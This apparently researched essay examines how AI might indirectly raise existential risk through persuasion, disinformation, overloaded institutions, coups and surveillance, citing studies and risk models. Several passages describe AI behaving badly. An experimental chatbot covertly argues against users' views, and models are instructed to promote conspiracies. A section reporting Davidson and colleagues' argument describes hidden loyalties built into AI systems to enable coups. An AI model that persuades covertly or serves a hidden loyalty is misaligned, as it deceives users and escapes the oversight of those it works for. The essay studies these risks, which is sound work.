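- Persuasion of individuals. Chatbots could talk people into false beliefs in private conversations. During a pandemic, they might convince people that a working vaccine was dangerous.
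- Cheap false content. A few people could use AI to produce thousands of fake articles, photos and recordings. In a military crisis, a forged recording could mislead leaders who had little time to check it.
- General distrust. People who know that anything could be fake may dismiss true evidence as well. In 1962, the United States showed the United Nations photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government in the Soviet position today could say that AI had generated the pictures.

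These would matter mainly by making the response to another catastrophe fail. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite scholars who think a world where truth had lost its meaning would be an existential catastrophe in itself.

Small changes in belief matter most when a response is close to failing. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person with a new disease would infect four others without precautions, and that precautions protect completely. If 76% of people take them, each case leads to 0.96 new cases and the outbreak shrinks, but at 74% each case leads to 1.04 and it grows. A two-point drop from 50% or 95% would not change whether the outbreak grows or shrinks.

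False content can be dangerous even if it convinces only one person. In December 2016, after a made-up story that Israel had threatened a nuclear attack, Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel replied that the story was false, and nothing came of it. The hoax worked without AI, but AI could have added a convincing video of the threat, and in a real crisis there might have been less time to check. Kempkey and colleagues worry that synthetic media will make it harder for rival governments to communicate in a crisis.

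### AI against champion debaters

The most thorough test of AI's persuasiveness is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations.

In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

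| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results.

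The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

In the policy debates, the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

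False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied. This suggests that a society can't rely on listeners to filter out falsehoods, which is a bigger problem for its ability to know what is true than the size of AI's lead over the debaters.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. But in an emergency, a false belief could cause harm within weeks, and an earlier study with the same lead researcher, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

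### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and got paid for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
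- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The result is compatible with Hackenburg's, since a single open conversation had a large effect in both studies. The 21 points measure people changing sides on a yes-or-no question, while the 12.9 points measure average movement along a scale. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. It also couldn't make three dozen claims in a quarter of an hour without making it obvious that it was trying to persuade.

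Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Very few people seem to want one. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI outside the laboratory.

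Covert persuasion could still change more minds in total. If 73 of 8,000 people accept an open conversation and 21% of them are won over, that adds about 15 supporters. A covert effect of one percentage point on all 8,000 would add 80. Only someone who controlled a chatbot that people already used could do this, so the greater danger may come from a company that runs a popular chatbot, or from a government or intruder able to alter it secretly.

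One percentage point of 100 million users is a million people. That could decide a close election, but it wouldn't convince a whole society that a pandemic was a hoax. A company would also struggle to keep such a programme secret from its own staff and from outside researchers who test its models.

An emergency might make covert persuasion more effective, because people would ask about the subject every day and many would not yet have made up their minds. Election experiments offer a little support for this. According to AIhub, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. In the United States, they moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. The effect may have been smaller there because Americans had already heard much more about their candidates. Repeating the eight-week experiment with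 an unfamiliar disease in the news would be a better test.

### Why persuasion is hard to see outside experiments

Some evidence suggests that AI is already useful to political campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But unlike advertisements, chatbots usually reach only people who seek them out.

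The cost of reaching people removes much of AI's advantage. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon cites an estimate that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. Tadepalli reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, somebody should have noticed the effects by now. The absence of such reports is good evidence against very large effects but much weaker evidence against small ones, since an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points and would miss a one-point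 shift.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

Governments have used AI mainly to produce content and help run their campaigns. In October 2026, OpenAI described two such campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* and said it had banned the accounts behind them.

The Russian campaign tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and apparently to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. It ran a supposed research centre whose local employees seem not to have known whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread so widely that fact-checkers investigated them and officials denied them. However, the operators used ChatGPT mostly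 to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and offered their articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

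OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A campaign scores 1 if it stays within a single community or platform, and 6 if it triggers a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence. The Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one 4. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact. In May 2024, none of the five operations described in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* scored above 2.

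The higher scores don't show that AI made the campaigns effective. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. However easily AI can write a story, an editor still has to accept it before it appears in a newspaper. OpenAI said the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. In June 2026 it described a campaign of Chinese origin against American data centres, but found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

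OpenAI is the main source of information about these campaigns, and the operators used its product. It can see what they typed, which outsiders can't. But it chooses what to publish, and it has an interest in appearing vigilant and perhaps in playing down how much its product helped. It can't see campaigns that use other companies' models or run an open-weight model on their own computers, and it may miss some that use ChatGPT.

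The figures also measure reach rather than belief. An outlet's 2 million followers didn't all read its articles, and those who did may not have believed them. Some claims of success come from the operators' own reports to their superiors, which they had reason to exaggerate.

### When true evidence stops convincing people

Distrust can spread even if no particular fake fools anyone. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe the "liar's dividend," in which someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake because people know that convincing fakes exist.

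People can be right to trust videos less when fakes become easier to make. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a government has attacked a village. If it has, there is a 90% chance that a video of the attack appears. If it hasn't, there is only a 1% chance that a convincing fake appears, because fakes are hard to make. Somebody who sees a video should then be about 91% sure that the attack happened. If AI raises the chance of a fake to 30%, the same video should leave them only 25% sure. Genuine videos are then much less useful as evidence, even though nobody has been fooled.

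Something like this may have happened in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months because of illness when the government released a video of him at the start of 2019. Critics suggested it was a deepfake, and about a week later soldiers attempted a coup. Forensic analysts never found any sign of manipulation. The president's long absence had already made people suspicious, so doubts about the video were at most one cause of the coup attempt.

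Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. They found that politicians could regain some support by falsely dismissing written reports of a scandal as misinformation, but not by dismissing video. They ran the tests between 2020 and 2022, when convincing AI video was much rarer, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

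Conversations with AI may also make people less sure of what they believe. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that these conversations could reduce people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that they could increase it. Lower confidence isn't always harmful, since some people are too sure of themselves, but it is dangerous when people need to act quickly on accurate information, such as an evacuation order.

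Warnings could protect people from false claims, but they could also make people ignore accurate ones. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short general warning before a conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive on issues where AI had been especially persuasive. Warnings are most useful if people still accept accurate information, and research on chatbots that try to correct false beliefs provides some evidence that they can.

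### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

In a 2024 experiment in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, which is surprising because many psychologists had thought such beliefs were almost immune to evidence.

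*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a study in which researchers contacted participants again after about 10 days and after two months, and found that the persuasive effect had lasted. Huxiu reports that a flaw was later found in the study's analysis, so later tests are important.

*Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of the conversation to find out why it works. When the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, the effect was much smaller. Of the people who had leaned towards a theory, 5.7% leaned against it afterwards, compared with 16.5% in the standard version. Roughly halving the length of the AI's replies made no detectable difference. This doesn't fully agree with Hackenburg's finding about volume, though the shorter replies still contained nearly 18 claims per conversation.

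Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect either, and belief still fell by about nine points. Accurate corrections may therefore still work after a warning that makes people more resistant to political persuasion. But the estimate was imprecise, and the studies covered different subjects. A direct test would be to give people the same warning before true and false arguments about one subject.

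The study conducted in conditions closest to an emergency is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). One of its experiments began about a week after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when people were still forming theories about the murder. Corrections are harder during an event because less evidence is available. In the early weeks of a pandemic, for example, an honest chatbot would often have to say that scientists didn't know yet.

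The same ability can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People also trusted AI more after it argued for the conspiracy.

Some of the results are encouraging. A later correction reversed the harm, and instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. When participants wrote mock social media posts, conversations arguing against conspiracies made the posts much more accurate, while conversations promoting conspiracies had little effect.

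AI's effect on false beliefs therefore depends heavily on how developers set up the most popular models. A propagandist can choose a model without such safeguards, but then has to persuade people to use it. Chatbots that correct false beliefs also have trouble reaching the people who hold them, since someone who believes a conspiracy theory rarely asks a chatbot to refute it. They may do better in public arguments on the social network X, where users already ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a claim is true, and everyone following the argument can see the answer.

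### From opinions to emergencies

The link between these findings and existential risk is very weak. The experiments measure what individuals think or, in a few cases, what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), for example, used real British petitions. Reports on influence campaigns measure reach. None of this research measures how well a society handles a catastrophe, or even a smaller emergency.

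A society can do better or worse than its members' opinions suggest. Health officials rely on laboratory tests, which a false post doesn't change, and people who believe a rumour may still follow the rules. But a small minority can keep a disease circulating, and a single misinformed leader can start a war. Changing someone's opinion may not change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the conversations with the most information, which are best at changing opinions, have been less effective at moving people to political action.

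Researchers could test the group effect directly with a simulated outbreak. They could put participants in groups of 20, with some playing officials, doctors and journalists and the rest playing residents, and give each group two weeks to work out what was spreading and contain it. The groups would fall at random into three conditions:

- Ordinary information, including some honest mistakes.
- The same information plus AI-generated forgeries and chatbots that argue for a false explanation.
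- The same forgeries and chatbots, but with a way to verify official messages and an accurate chatbot that anyone can consult.

The main result would be the number of groups that contained the outbreak in time. Researchers should also record how often groups rejected a genuine warning, to distinguish general distrust from belief in falsehoods. If 70% of groups succeeded with ordinary information and 50% under attack, about 90 groups per condition would usually be enough to detect the difference. That would require 5,400 people, which is fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited, but two weeks of their time would cost far more than a 14-minute chat.

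A game can't reproduce the fear and exhaustion of a real disaster. Spreading falsehoods during one would be unethical, but researchers could offer an accurate chatbot to randomly chosen households before the hurricane season. When a storm came, they could compare how many households in each group left after an official evacuation order, and how quickly. They could also ask people what false claims they had seen and whether they had doubted the order.

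## Does AI weaken the institutions that handle crises?

People are more likely to contain a disaster if their institutions notice it early, decide what to do, carry it out and persuade the public to cooperate. In a pandemic, scientific reviewers judge which findings to trust, regulators approve vaccines, governments decide whether to close schools, and courts rule on whether the closures are legal. Treaty bodies try to stop states from deliberately creating diseases that could cause a pandemic.

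Some of these institutions were weak long before AI. Ord gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat it. The convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

AI could weaken institutions further by giving them more work than they can handle. A leader could also use AI to make them too obedient, by replacing officials who might refuse an order or watching everyone who might object.

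### More papers than reviewers can read

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its previous two editions and lists 1,665 for 2027. The 99-member committee that chooses among them has nearly 17 papers per member, and several people have to read each paper.

According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Submissions have grown at other conferences too, and those to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year. Many of the extra papers may be correct, so reviewers can't simply reject every paper written with AI's help.

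STOC now limits each author to five papers and publishes every submission under its authors' names. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require a 20 to 30 minute video talk by an author, and the committee treats a paper without one as withdrawn. Writing a difficult paper used to take so much effort that few people submitted one they didn't understand. The video requirement restores some of that effort, because an author who let AI do the work still has to learn the proof well enough to explain it.

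The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the rules, it received more than 1,600, though the number might have been higher without them. ICLR set different limits of 20 papers per author, and one for anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field.

A conference can ration its reviewers' time like this without endangering anyone, but a body that receives warnings often can't. Imagine a health agency that can investigate 50 reports a week and receives 50, one of which describes a dangerous new disease. If AI helps people send 500 reports, and staff can't tell from the text which ones are serious, the important report has a one in ten chance of being investigated that week. A limit of five reports per doctor might exclude the important one. The agency could use AI to sort the reports, but the software would have to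 recognise a disease that nobody had seen before.

### People without lawyers in American courts

Courts are a closer comparison, because they can't turn people away to save time. Americans have had a legal right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) contrasts courts with the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which temporarily closed to submissions in 2023 after a flood of AI-written stories. A magazine can also hire more editors, but only Congress can add federal judges.

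Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was roughly 11% for about two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase came mostly in areas such as consumer credit and civil rights, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases, which need more expertise, saw almost no increase. *The New Pro Se* (2026) finds a similar rise, from 11.3% to 16.9%.

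These cases also generate more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of motions, orders and other entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158% above its average before AI, and the cases weren't ending any sooner.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that self-represented cases in the 89 main federal districts rose by 62% between 2019 and 2025, while cases with lawyers on both sides fell by 3%. Because lawyers still handle most cases, these figures imply that the total rose by only about 4%. The main problem for the courts is that a larger share of cases now needs extra attention, since judges have to read an amateur's complaint generously and explain procedures that a lawyer would know.

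It is hard to say how much of this AI caused. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved causation. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. It suggests that rising household debt brought more people who couldn't afford a lawyer to court, and that in 2025 federal agencies stopped pursuing many cases on the public's behalf.

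Debt alone probably doesn't explain the change. In the 89 districts, the self-represented share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022, including during the 2008 financial crisis. (Georgetown Law, however, reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012.) The retreat of federal agencies is harder to rule out as a cause, because it coincided with the largest yearly jump.

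AI-writing detectors don't settle the question either. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 18% of a sample of complaints from early 2026. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) found that a detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. After calibrating their method on filings that contained invented citations, the Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints, though some of the people who filed them would have sued anyway.

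A rise in lawsuits can also be good if it means that someone cheated by a lender, for example, can now go to court. Georgetown Law objects to treating such people as a burden. But *The New Pro Se* finds that complaints flagged as AI-written are more likely to be dismissed and no more likely to win, so at least some of the extra work seems to help nobody.

In an emergency, the main danger is delay. A little extra work can cause a long delay if an institution is already near its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, with one office and requests that arrive at random:

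Average time to finish a request = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a court can rule on 100 emergency requests a week and receives 90, a request waits a tenth of a week for a ruling on average, or less than a day. If the court receives 98, the average wait rises to half a week. At 100 or more, the backlog keeps growing. A 4% increase in requests could therefore be a serious problem for a busy court but hardly noticeable in a quiet one.

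### Trust and the spread of Covid-19

A quick decision achieves little if people ignore it. The best-known evidence on this comes from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers adjusted infection rates to make countries more comparable, then checked whether those rates were linked to health-care capacity, quality of government, trust and official pandemic-preparedness scores.

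The preparedness scores were not associated with infection rates, but trust was. The researchers estimated the effect of raising trust everywhere to at least Denmark's level, which is at about the 75th percentile. If the associations are causal, infections worldwide would have been 12.9% lower (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%) with that much trust in government and 40.3% lower (24.3% to 51.4%) with that much trust between people. The ranges don't overlap, so trust between people may matter more than trust in government.

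It is a big assumption that the associations are causal. Countries where people trust each other also tend to differ in other ways, such as having less corruption, and any of these differences might slow a disease. The study itself linked corruption to more infections. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* uses surveys from 2002 to 2018, so the pandemic can't have caused the trust levels they recorded. It found lower mortality where trust was higher, but it suggests that income inequality may partly explain this.

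Differences in testing could distort the results too. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found more complete data in countries where people trusted health workers, perhaps because those people were more willing to get tested. Better testing makes a country look worse, so this would hide some of the benefit of trust.

Even if trust prevents infections, nobody has measured how much AI reduces it. AI-generated misinformation might lower trust a little or a lot, or it might mainly affect people who already distrusted their government. Societies with little trust also survived Covid. The study gives good reason to think that public cooperation matters in a pandemic, but it doesn't show that AI has made existential catastrophe more likely by weakening that cooperation.

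### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

People also have power over their rulers because they can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops' commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a check on leaders, who have always needed many people to fight, collect taxes and run ministries. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader could replace people who might refuse orders with obedient AI systems. A company could also build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later relied on, or a small group could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than anyone else's at planning and cyberattacks.

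Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If the commanders decide independently, the plotters have about a 12% chance of getting all 20. If AI replaces 15 of them, the plotters need only the other five, and their chance rises to about 59%. Real commanders watch one another and often refuse together, so the numbers would differ, but plotters would still gain by needing fewer people.

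AI could instead strengthen the check on illegal orders. Copies of a model tend to behave alike, so if its makers trained it to refuse illegal orders, nearly every copy might refuse. But anyone able to change the model could remove all the refusals at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI systems in government to follow the law rather than any one person. They also want auditors to check for hidden loyalties, and several independent parties to have access to the most capable systems.

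No government has yet replaced its army or civil service with AI, and doing so would probably take many years, so the argument is a forecast, unlike the figures on courts and conferences. It is still a strong argument, because it depends only on AI that can do the work and follows orders, which governments and companies are trying to build.

### Cheap surveillance

Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 people. At that ratio, China would need nearly 8 million. AI can read messages and match faces at a small fraction of the cost of human staff.

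Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research by Steven Feldstein, who found AI surveillance in every major region of the world, in both advanced democracies and closed dictatorships. Private companies supply much of it. More than 2,000 American police departments had partnerships with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. Feldstein also found that even democracies with strong courts often failed to protect people's rights in these programmes. These findings show that AI surveillance has spread widely, but not that it has kept any government in power longer.

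The Stasi's history is also a reason not to assume that surveillance would keep a government in power. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition in 1989, but the East German government still fell. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not stop them. A regime can use surveillance to identify whom to arrest, but it still needs someone to make the arrests. Surveillance would therefore be much more dangerous combined with AI police or soldiers, which could act on the information without the doubts that human officers might have.

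### Weak governments and permanent tyranny

An overloaded court or an ignored health agency could let a pandemic or war become an existential catastrophe. A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if its institutions worked efficiently.

Bales makes a similar distinction and points out that one danger could lead to the other. AI might weaken a state until a small group could seize it, and then make the new rulers extremely strong. AI might also weaken some states while strengthening others.

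A regime would have to be extremely stable to be permanent. One with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.01%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. AI would have to protect it against succession disputes, economic failure and mutinies as well as public protest. The regime would also have to control the whole world, or at least be safe from every country it didn't control, since a tyranny in one country leaves the rest of humanity with a future.

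AI that helps a government handle crises can also weaken the checks on its leader. Software that lets a few officials run a national vaccination programme makes a government better at handling a pandemic, but the leader then needs fewer officials, so there are fewer people who might refuse an order. To get the benefit without the danger, a government has to keep courts, legislators or auditors who can see what the software is doing and stop it.

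### Whether the rules are keeping up

Lawmakers have begun to respond to advanced AI. Three American states have passed laws on companies that develop the most powerful systems. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe these laws.

| State | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of safety incidents within 15 days |
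| New York | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar rules, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The laws have quickly become stricter. New York gives developers a fifth of the time that California does to report an incident. But the first audits will come more than five years after the release of ChatGPT, and AI has already changed enormously since then. The penalties are also small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's yearly revenue.

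These laws mainly help governments notice danger. An incident report that arrives within 72 hours is useful only if someone at the agency can understand it and has the power to act. The laws also apply to developers, so they do little about a government that uses AI to watch its citizens or replace its officials. Whistleblower protection might help if an employee discovered that a company was building a hidden loyalty into its models.

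How fast an institution can adapt depends largely on who has to agree. STOC's committee changed its rules by a vote, in time for the next conference. Federal courts need Congress to give them more judges. Treaty bodies need the consent of many governments, including some that benefit from weak rules. Countries spent years negotiating a system to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

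## Can AI's indirect contribution to existential risk be estimated?

Estimating AI's indirect contribution means comparing the existential risk from other causes with and without advanced AI. Researchers cannot observe either risk, but they can split a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities.

Ord's figure for nuclear war is a causal chain estimate of this kind. In a 2020 database of existential risk estimates, the researcher Michael Aird records the two steps behind it. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a hundred years at 5%, and the chance that such a war would destroy humanity's potential at 2%. Multiplying them gives a risk of one in a thousand. If AI raised the chance of war from 5% to 6%, it would add 0.02 percentage points of existential risk.

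The 2% matters as much as the 5%, and there have been no full-scale nuclear wars to check it against. Two other estimates in the database for the risk from nuclear war over roughly the same period are 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold difference. Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Clare's model of great-power war

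In 2022, Stephen Clare published a more detailed chain for great-power war, based mostly on research done at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Clare considered the United States, China, India and Russia. He put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%.

The model has several routes from war to existential catastrophe:

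- Nuclear weapons. The war has to become nuclear, and the explosions have to cause a severe nuclear winter. Clare thought the chance of such a winter after a large exchange was perhaps 5%.
- Future weapons. States invent something far more destructive than today's weapons, use it, and do damage that humanity can't undo.
- A permanent tyranny. Clare gave a 1% chance that a totalitarian state would take over the world after a war, and a 1% chance that its rule would then last forever. Together that makes one in 10,000.
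- A second disaster. The war leaves humanity too weak to survive whatever comes next. Clare put this at about one in 10,000 as well, because civilisation would probably recover quickly and disasters that could finish it off are rare.

The total came to between 1% and 2% before 2100. More than 99% of it runs through future weapons, for which Clare used these ranges:

| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
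|---|---|---|
| States invent the new weapons | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| Someone uses them, by accident or on purpose | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |

Clare found it hard to imagine what these weapons would be, so nearly all of the estimate rests on judgements about unknown technology. Such weapons are still worth considering, since a military planner in 1930 could not have described a hydrogen bomb. Clare expected some of the probabilities to change tenfold with more research, and reported that several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it had no feedback loops. For example, a new weapon can make rivals more hostile, which can then speed up work on the next one.

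For AI, the most important omission is international tension, which Clare did not quantify because Clare was too unsure of its overall effect. Clare thought tension could raise existential risk even without war, by making states less willing to cooperate and more willing to build dangerous weapons. But it could also lower the risk, because hostile states might invest more in defences and a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once.

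Much of AI's indirect effect would come through this missing part. If rivalry over AI made states cooperate less on biosecurity, and this raised Ord's 3.3% risk from engineered pandemics by a twentieth of its value, that would add about 0.17 percentage points of existential risk, even if the great powers never fought each other.

### How likely a war is

There have been about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years. If that rate still held, there would be an 80% chance of at least one in the next 80 years. But at that rate, the peace since 1945 had only a 20% chance of lasting this long, so the risk may have fallen. Nuclear deterrence, trade and democracy could each explain a lower risk, though a 20% chance is large enough that the long peace could also be luck.

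Clare later weighed this evidence in the 80,000 Hours profile of great-power conflict. Adjusting the historical rate for a possible decline gave a 22% chance of a major war by 2050 and 45% by 2100. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave similar figures in 2023, including a 20% chance of a third world war before 2050. Clare concluded that the chance of some kind of great-power war by 2050 was about one in three.

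These forecasts don't isolate AI's effect. People forecasting war in 2023 presumably allowed for whatever they expected AI to do, so part of AI's contribution is already included in the 20% or the one in three. To separate it, the same people would also have to forecast war in a world without advanced AI.

### Whether past wars can show the risk of extinction

The same profile puts the risk that a war itself ruins humanity's long-term future this century at 0.05% to 2%. At the low end, 80,000 Hours assumes that conventional war, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI and other future weapons contribute 0.005% each, for a total of 0.025%. Unlike in the 2022 model, no single type of weapon accounts for most of the risk.

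The high end draws on work by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who fitted a statistical curve to deaths in wars since 1816. Extending the curve to the whole world population gives each war at least a one in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. With 50 wars in the next century, the risk would be about 1.5%. Clare thought this was too high, because leaders would have every reason to stop long before the last survivors died, and chose 1%. Doubling both ends to allow for wars that do permanent damage without causing extinction gives the final range.

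Braumoeller's curve is a power law, in which the probability of a war falls only slowly as its size grows. In typical estimates, a war twice as deadly is about a third as likely. Most wars are small, but the curve gives even enormous wars some probability. In an earlier review, Clare and a colleague, Rani Martin, found seven studies that fitted power laws to war deaths. Only two tested other curves, and both found alternatives that fitted well.

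The estimated risk depends heavily on the choice of curve. One critic fitted about a hundred types of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years from 1816 to 2014 and arrived at a yearly extinction risk of about six in 100 trillion. The power law implied about one in 8,000, two billion times higher. In the worst year of the period, combatant deaths alone came to 0.15% of the world's population, so the analysis has to extrapolate several hundredfold beyond the data to reach extinction.

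The critic's curves that fitted the data almost perfectly gave yearly extinction risks ranging from zero to 15.7%, so the data do little to narrow the estimate. Aaron Clauset, who has published some of the leading statistical work on the size of wars, told the critic that nobody should believe estimates that go so far beyond the evidence.

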